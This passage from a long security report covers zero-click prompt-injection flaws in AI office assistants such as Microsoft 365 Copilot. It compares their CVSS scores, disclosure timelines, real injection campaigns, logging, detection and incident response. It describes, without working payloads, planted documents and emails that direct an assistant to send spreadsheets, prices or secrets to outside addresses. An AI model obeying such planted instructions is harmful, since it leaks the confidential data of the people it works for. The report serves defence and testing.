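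Microsoft rated all three kinds of damage high for CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301). ISS is then 0.915, the impact is 5.873, and the total of 8.708 rounds up to 8.8. If Microsoft had counted only the exposed data, CoSnitch would have scored 6.5, the same as SearchLeak. Counting some integrity damage is easy to justify, because Varonis also changed what Copilot remembered about the user. The high rating for availability is harder to explain, since the published attack didn't stop Copilot from working. Without any availability damage, the score would be 8.1.

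### Why EchoLeak and the ReLeak sandbox flaw scored higher

EchoLeak and ReLeak also exposed data without a click, but both scored well above 7.5. The likely reason is a rating called scope. Scope changes when a flaw in one part of a system lets an attacker damage a part that other security controls protect. Escaping from a code sandbox is a standard example. When scope changes, the formula becomes

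Impact = 7.52(ISS − 0.029) − 3.25(ISS − 0.02)¹⁵,

and CVSS multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08. For a flaw that exposes only data and needs no click, this gives 8.51, which rounds up to 8.6. That is the score Faisal reports for ReLeak's sandbox flaw. A flaw with unchanged scope and slight damage to integrity and availability would also score 8.6, so the number alone doesn't prove which vector Microsoft used, but a changed scope is the natural rating for a sandbox escape.

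Adding low damage to integrity raises the score to 9.29, which rounds up to EchoLeak's 9.3. An easy network attack that needs no account and no click scores 9.3 only when the scope changes, one type of damage is rated high and another is rated low. With EchoLeak, the high rating must be for the stolen data.

Analysts could disagree about EchoLeak's severity. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a score of 9.3 beside a vector that works out to 7.5, with unchanged scope and damage only to confidentiality. The scope rating depends on whether a planted email that controls Copilot has crossed a security boundary, which is debatable because Copilot was allowed to read both the email and the stolen data.

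The rating for user action is debatable too. EchoLeak's victim didn't have to click on anything but did have to ask Copilot a question. If an analyst counted asking a question as a user action, EchoLeak's score would fall from 9.3 to 8.2 and ReLeak's from 8.6 to 7.4. The published ratings are reasonable, because most people wouldn't describe ordinary use of an assistant as falling for an attack. But a difference of about one point between two assistant flaws may reflect only how an analyst interpreted "user action".

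### What the score leaves out

A CVSS base score doesn't include a success rate, so an attack that works in 80% of attempts and one that works in 2% can both score 7.5. The attack complexity rating reflects part of this difference, but it has only two levels.

The CVSS score also does not measure how much data the assistant can reach. The highest confidentiality rating could describe the theft of one important password or an entire mailbox. SearchLeak could expose anything in a company's mail and files that the victim could search, yet CoSnitch scored 2.3 points higher. CVSS does not account for how long an attacker keeps access or whether the victim would notice.

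CVSS and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rank the font flaw and SearchLeak in opposite orders. CISA rates a flaw's technical impact as "partial" or "total". It rated the font flaw "total", as GCVE's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) shows, and SearchLeak "partial", according to another tracking page, *CVE-2026-42824*.

A company can adjust a CVSS score for its own circumstances. An optional setting for organisations where confidentiality is unusually important multiplies the value for exposed data by 1.5. A law firm might reasonably use this setting, which for SearchLeak raises ISS to 0.84, the impact to 5.393 and the score from 6.5 to 8.3.

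Microsoft's records also include a temporal score, which accounts for whether a fix exists. For SearchLeak it is 5.7, because CVSS multiplies 6.5 by 0.91 for having no proven exploit and by 0.95 for having an official fix. The reduction for a fix is small because, with ordinary software, many customers haven't installed it. Such a small reduction makes little sense for a flaw that Microsoft has already fixed for everyone.

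For the purchasing assistant, the security team should use the CVSS score only as a starting point. It should also record how often the attack works on the company's own setup, which folders the attack can reach, whether data can leave, and whether the problem persists in a new chat. These facts are much more useful than the score for deciding which flaw to deal with first.

### Fixes that customers can't see

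OpenAI fixed Codex's list of permitted commands in version 0.95.0. Customers could check the version number, compare the new version with the old one and delay the update if it caused problems. Microsoft 365 Copilot customers can't do this, because Microsoft changes the service on its own servers. In its SearchLeak record, Microsoft says that it had already fully mitigated the flaw and that customers need do nothing, although TechRadar's headline told readers to "patch now". Microsoft says the CVE exists "to provide further transparency".

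Server-side fixes protect every customer at once, including those who would never have installed an update. But customers lose most of the evidence they would normally have about a fix. They can't keep an old version to confirm that their test worked before the fix, and they may not know when the fix happened, because the record's publication date shows only that it happened by then. Microsoft had already fixed the SearchLeak flaw when it published the record on 4 June 2026, so a company searching its logs for an attack would not know exactly where to stop.

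The CVE record may also appear late or in an unexpected place. Faisal reports that two of ReLeak's three identifiers were still marked "reserved", without full records, when the researchers published. ChatMate's record is under Microsoft's container service. A company that relies on an automatic CVE feed for its products could therefore miss both attacks.

Customers should ask the vendor for the information that a version number would otherwise have given them:

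- the dates on which the flaw first became usable and on which the fix reached their region
- every product and application that had the flaw
- whether the vendor closed the route by which data left, retrained the model or only added a filter
- whether the vendor searched its logs for attacks on this customer, and how far back those logs go.

Some vendors will refuse to answer, particularly about the fix, because the details could help attackers get around it. Sharing the dates and the list of products is much less risky.

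### Retesting for variants

The tester should start a retest by repeating the original attack in a test account, as many times as its earlier success rate requires. The tester also has to confirm that the assistant read the injected document, because if the search doesn't find the document, the attack will fail regardless of the fix. A harmless marker word in the same passage as the injection makes this easy to check.

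The next step is to directly ask the assistant to send an invented price by the same route. If the original document fails but the direct request still works, the vendor has probably changed the model or a filter and left the route in place. A reworded document may then still succeed.

Past fixes suggest which variants to try:

| What the tester changes | Why it is worth trying |
|---|---|
| The wording | Microsoft's April update stopped Måløy's original Word prompt, but a different prompt altered financial figures six days later |
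| The product | Microsoft fixed automatic prompts in Reprompt's consumer Copilot, but Varonis also found them in the company version |
| The way in | SearchLeak used a link and Bing; ReLeak used an email and Bing |
| The date of the test | Tenable found ChatGPT's automatic prompts still working a month after OpenAI's first fix |

Cato's team reported the ReLeak flaws, which also involved Bing, between 29 July and 20 August 2026, 55 to 77 days after Microsoft published the SearchLeak record. It is unclear whether Microsoft had left part of the earlier route open or Cato had found a new one. In either case, testing only SearchLeak's original link would not have revealed the ReLeak flaws.

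Taler points out that SearchLeak needed all three weaknesses: the automatic prompt, the late filter and Bing's fetching of outside addresses. Fixing any one would have stopped that attack. But if a vendor fixes only one, a later attack may use the other two and find a substitute for the third. A retest should therefore check each weakness separately, even when the complete attack no longer works.

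The vendor is better placed than its customers to check a fix, because it can run the old and new versions side by side and turn every reported attack into an automated test. It should rerun those tests whenever it changes the model, since a fix that depends on the model's behaviour may stop working after an update.

### How long disclosure took

According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), EchoLeak was discovered and reported in January 2025 and published on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it. BeyondMachines dates the report of Reprompt to 31 August 2025 and the fix to 13 January 2026. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025 and published it on the day it was fixed.

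Faisal gives the fix date for each of the three ReLeak flaws and the period in which Cato reported them. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the same fix dates. The table counts calendar days and gives a range where only the month or period of a report is known. A dash marks a missing date.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Published | Report to fix | Report to publication |
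|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | 11 June 2025 | At most 161 days | 131–161 days |
| Reprompt | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | January 2026 | 135 days | 135–153 days |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 230–260 days | 230–260 days |
| Måløy's Word attack | 6 March 2026 | Open at publication | 28 July 2026 | More than 144 days | 144 days |
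| SearchLeak | – | By 4 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | – | – |
| ChatMate | – | Before publication | 30 July 2026 | – | – |
| ReLeak: code sandbox | 29 July–20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 28–50 days | 105–127 days |
| ReLeak: generated files | 29 July–20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 83–105 days | 105–127 days |
| ReLeak: image through Bing | 29 July–20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 87–109 days | 105–127 days |
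| Rovo's web tool | – | Not confirmed by 8 August 2026 | 5 August 2026 | – | – |
| Grok | – | – | 2026 | – | – |

The CVSS score is a poor guide to how quickly Microsoft acted. Microsoft's fastest known fix in the table was for ReLeak's sandbox flaw, which scored 8.6, and its slowest was for CoSnitch, which scored 8.8. The sample is far too small to establish a pattern, and a single sandbox escape may be easier to fix than a set of problems involving links, connectors and memory.

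Many security researchers give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Reprompt and CoSnitch both took much longer to fix, so a strict 90-day limit would have revealed them while attackers could still use them. But customers can't protect themselves from a flaw they haven't heard of, and an attacker may find it before it is published. Microsoft credits three people for CoSnitch in separate entries, one of them a Microsoft employee. This suggests that more than one person found it independently, and an attacker could have found it too. If an attacker had a 5% chance of finding a flaw each month, the chance of finding it within eight months would be about 34%.

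As a compromise, Måløy published while the Word attack still worked, which let companies turn Copilot off in Word, but withheld the prompt. Withholding it probably delayed imitators less than it would have a few years ago, because attackers can now have AI agents generate and test new wordings, as Cato's researchers did for ReLeak.

PromptArmor published its Rovo findings before anyone could confirm a fix. That gave administrators a reason to stop trusting the web search setting, but it also gave attackers a description of the attack. Publishing early is easier to justify when customers can turn off the affected feature than when only the vendor can act.

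With software that customers install, researchers often delay publication after a fix so that people can update. That reason doesn't apply when the vendor fixes the flaw on its own servers. Check Point still waited 38 days to publish the hidden internet connection it found in ChatGPT. The Hacker News (2026) dates OpenAI's fix to 20 February, and Check Point Research published on 30 March. Such a delay can still be useful if the researchers and the vendor spend it looking for variants. Cato had another reason to wait after Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw, because the two remaining ReLeak routes stayed open for almost two more months.

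### What each side gains from the announcement

Varonis, Cato, Check Point, Tenable and PromptArmor all sell security products or services. A flaw with a memorable name, a "critical" label and a claim to be the first of its kind brings them attention. Varonis ends its CoSnitch article by offering a product demonstration. This doesn't make their findings false, but it gives them a reason to stress what an attack could reach and say little about how often it failed.

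Vendors have an interest in low severity ratings, which attract less attention, and in silent fixes, which attract almost none. A vendor also decides whether a report is in scope, how much to pay for it and which ratings go into the flaw's CVSS score. Microsoft deserves some credit for publishing CVEs for flaws it could have fixed without telling anyone, and for labelling SearchLeak "Critical" when the CVSS formula gave it a medium score.

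Researchers and vendors often say that nobody exploited a flaw, but vendors have more evidence to check. Varonis saw no evidence of attacks using CoSnitch, but it couldn't search Microsoft's logs. Microsoft can, and it recorded that nobody had exploited the flaw. Even Microsoft could miss a theft that looked like an employee asking Copilot about their email. A customer with sensitive data should therefore ask how the vendor searched for attacks and what period the search covered, and should check any logs of its own.

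## Watching for attacks and recovering from one

A customer needs to know what an attack looks like before it can search its logs for one, and there are few real examples to learn from. Criminals have certainly begun planting instructions for assistants, but there is much less evidence that assistants obey them.

### What is known of real attacks

In August 2026, the press reported that criminals were building tools for indirect prompt injection. The reports drew on *Notes from Underground*, published in July by Proofpoint, an email security company. Proofpoint found sellers on closed forums offering tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with injected instructions, from about $150 a month. One sample PDF was an ordinary confidentiality agreement that also contained instructions for an AI agent to send every spreadsheet to an outside address. VirusTotal, a service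 that runs many virus scanners, did not flag it.

Proofpoint called the techniques experimental and doubted that an agent would read the text where the seller had put it. It had not seen criminals use such emails regularly or at scale, and it suspected they had little reason to switch from tricking people while that still worked so well.

Real emails of this kind appeared in October. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one analysed by the security company Barracuda. It had a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text meant to make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. Another example, an invoice, tried to make the assistant add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details, which is the fraud a purchasing department should fear most. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign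 was. Hidden text reaches the model only if the tool extracts it (Arntz, 2026, *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*).

The best measurements come from the public web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a large web archive, for 3,963 known phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one address in 124,000. Two internet-scanning services raised the total to 15,387 instructions, some with more than one purpose:

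| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, site or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Only four of the 13 sought secrets, while the other nine asked for the system's standing instructions. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the planted text's highest success rate was 8%, on smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

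Google reported similar results from its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, search manipulation and attempts to keep AI systems away, and a few crude attempts at theft. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the increase could be only a few pages.

Both scans looked for familiar phrases, so they would miss a planted instruction that reads like office procedure. They also didn't cover private email. They are good evidence that mass data theft through web pages was rare at the time, but they provide very little evidence about targeted attacks, such as a PDF sent to one purchasing department.

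Other real cases have various motives. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. According to *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026), Alibaba Cloud was sending AI agents prompts that sought local data, to combat abuse of its service, and has said it will stop. The 31 companies that tried to plant favourable memories in assistants were advertising. None of these reports confirms that an injected document made an office assistant give a company's data to a criminal.

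### How far to trust "no known exploitation"

A theft through an assistant could easily go unreported. The victim sees a normal answer, and KnowBe4's *Prompt Injection and the Rise of Agentic Risk* notes that there may be no outside login to trigger an alert. If each successful attack had a 10% chance of being noticed and made public, there would be a 5% chance that none of the first 28 had been reported (0.9²⁸).

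Customers can remain unaware of a theft for months, as happened in a case that didn't involve planted instructions. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing a unique web address and fake login details. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that outsiders opened the addresses and used the credentials. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes thefts at three companies that host AI models, which went on for months before outside researchers exposed them.

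The lack of reports is still some evidence that such attacks have not succeeded on a large scale. Criminals usually sell stolen data or demand money for it, so thousands of successful attacks would probably have come to light by now. But a single theft of rivals' quotes might never be discovered, because the dishonest supplier would only offer a slightly lower price.

### What to record

To reconstruct an attack, an investigator needs three records from each session:

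| Record | What it can show | In the supplier's case |
|---|---|---|
| Every document that entered the context window, with its extracted text | Where the instruction came from | The PDF, including its hidden text |
| Every tool call, with its full arguments and result | What the assistant looked for and did | A search for rivals' prices |
| Every outside address contacted, in full, and the machine that contacted it | What left, and by which route | An address containing "48317.26" |

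Each record should include the session number and exact time, because the order of events often matters more than any single event. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) lists unexpected file access or outgoing connections as signs of an attack, particularly after an agent has processed outside content. A log that lists file searches but not the documents processed before them can't show that sequence.

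The system should save the extracted text itself, since the original may disappear. In one of Proofpoint's examples, a calendar invitation contained instructions for the agent to send data and then delete the instruction. The assistant must not be able to edit the logs, and few people should be able to read them, because they will contain some of the company's most confidential material. Keeping the logs for at least a year is sensible. CoSnitch became public at least 230 days after Varonis reported it, so a company with 90 days of logs could not have checked most of that period.

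The four largest vendors offer business customers some activity records, but coverage varies by product and plan, and administrators shouldn't assume that any vendor's records include all three. Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log now records changes to memory. ChatGPT's "Talked to Gmail" label doesn't identify which emails ChatGPT read. For all four products, including Gemini and Claude, the administrator should test the exact plan the company has bought to see which of the three it records.

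An administrator can test what the logs record in less than an hour. An employee uploads a file containing a marker word, asks the assistant to search the mailbox for a second word, and has it open a page on the company's test server. The administrator then looks for the file, the search term and the page's full address in the logs. If the address is missing and the request came from the vendor's servers, the company has no other way to record it. File storage and email systems often keep their own logs, which can at least show what a connector opened.

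### Signs of an attack and their innocent explanations

Hidden text is not always a sign of an attack on an AI assistant. Microsoft searched email for a set of invisible characters that can hide instructions from people. Its first search kept flagging the flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. Microsoft excluded those emojis, and the remaining matches rose from about 21,000 on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day. A phishing campaign was using the characters to split words such as "funding" so that email filters wouldn't recognise them. The messages Microsoft sampled contained no instructions for an AI.

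OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) describes another campaign that added hidden, harmless text to confuse filters. Searching for suspicious phrases is also unreliable, because articles and training material about prompt injection contain them. About half of the matches that Khodayari and colleagues reviewed were not planted instructions.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What helps to tell them apart |
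|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email or file | Flag emojis, filter evasion, speaker notes | Whether the text addresses an assistant |
| The assistant opens files unrelated to the request | A broad or clumsy search | Whether an outside document mentions those files |
| A request to an unfamiliar address | An ordinary image or software download | Whether the address contains company data |
| A summary includes a task that isn't on the page | A model error, or text in an attachment | The extracted text |
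| A new memory praises a supplier | The employee asked the assistant to save it | The conversation in which it was saved |
| A new inbox rule hides security alerts | The employee was tired of them | The employee, asked by phone |

The last sign is an email rule that hides alerts. ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* (2026) reports that in a simulation by Barracuda, testers who started with a compromised account first used the AI to create such a rule.

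Alerting only when several signs of an attack appear in the same session keeps the number of alerts manageable. Suppose a company has 50,000 sessions a month, and the assistant opens unrelated files in 2% of them and contacts an unfamiliar address in 1%. Separate alerts would flag 1,000 and 500 sessions. If the two signs were independent, only about ten sessions would have both. The real number would be higher, because an ordinary research task can involve both, but a person could still review those sessions.

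A company can also borrow Dragos's method and put a fake price quote in the purchasing folder, containing a unique web address or a login that leads nowhere. The assistant may open the file during a legitimate search, so opening it is only weak evidence of an attack. If an outsider uses the login, that is very strong evidence that data has leaked.

Customers can also use Microsoft's new email filter. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that Defender quarantines messages it identifies as prompt injection and treats them as high-confidence phishing. Microsoft scheduled general release for October 2026, for customers with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5, and planned a separate detection label for these messages. Security teams can use the label to count and investigate detected messages, but not to find those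 the filter missed.

### Responding to the supplier's proposal

Suppose the log shows that the assistant read the supplier's PDF, searched for rivals' quotes and then contacted an unknown address. The security team should respond in this order:

1. Stop the session and suspend the employee's access to the assistant. Closing the chat or pressing the stop button may not be enough, as Reprompt and the Copilot Cowork attack showed. The team should save the conversation and logs before anyone deletes them.
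2. Disconnect the mailbox, file storage and other connectors, and cancel any scheduled tasks. The team should also withdraw the assistant's permission within each connected service, in case an outsider has copied a connector's token.
3. Revoke the employee's login tokens on every device, then change the password from a clean computer. Any password or API key in a file the assistant opened needs replacing too.
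4. Find and remove the document. This means searching every mailbox, shared folder and calendar for copies, because an invitation can remain in the calendar after someone deletes the email. The team keeps one copy in restricted storage as evidence.
5. Inspect saved memories, skills, inbox rules and every file the assistant has written since it first read the proposal. Someone should also check recent changes to suppliers' bank details.
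6. Work out what data was in reach.
7. Notify those affected.

The first three steps should take minutes, and the team shouldn't delay them to confirm that the attack is real. If it's a false alarm, the employee only goes without the assistant for an afternoon.

Nobody should ask a connected assistant to examine the PDF, because attackers have started to include text aimed at the investigator's AI as well. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a group that put such text in a malicious script. It is safer to run an ordinary text extractor on an isolated computer.

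For the sixth step, the team needs three lists: the data that left, the files the assistant opened, and the files it could have opened. Suppose an outgoing address contained five prices, the assistant had opened 40 files, and the employee had access to 12,000. With complete logs, the team can confirm that the five prices left and check whether anything else from the 40 files did. Without complete logs, it may have to treat all 12,000 files as exposed. The exit route can narrow the estimate, because an image address carries far less data than a code sandbox can send. If the attacker had a two-way channel, the PDF alone can't show what was taken.

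The company may have to tell the rival suppliers, whose contracts often require it to keep their quotes confidential. Colleagues who relied on the summary or received files made from it also need to know. The team should phone the supplier that sent the proposal, using a number already on file, because an intruder may control the supplier's mailbox. If personal data was involved and the company is in the UK, it generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. That doesn't leave time to wait for a vendor's full investigation, so the first report may have to be incomplete.

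Before reconnecting anything, the team should repeat the attack with invented data in a test account. It can then restore one connector at a time and watch the logs.

### What only the vendor can do

The company can complete most of these steps and still be vulnerable if the flaw is in the vendor's servers, because deleting the PDF doesn't stop another one from working. Adversa reported the flaw in Grok in June 2026, and the assistant was still leaking data in August, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). Customers couldn't fix the flaw themselves, but they could stop using Grok for outside content.

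The vendor may also hold the only record of what data the attacker took, as in an attack like ShadowLeak. Only the vendor can search other customers' sessions for the supplier's PDF, which might show whether it was aimed at one company or hundreds. The vendor also controls any copies of the conversation in its own systems and any background job still processing a generated file.

The company should therefore contact the vendor on the first day, before routine deletion removes the evidence. It should give the account, session number and exact times, and ask the vendor to preserve its logs, end all server-side activity from the session, and list every address its tools contacted. The contract can set a deadline for the answer, which is much easier to negotiate before an attack. Until the vendor confirms that it has closed the route, the company should keep the affected function switched off,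 even if employees have to read the proposals themselves.
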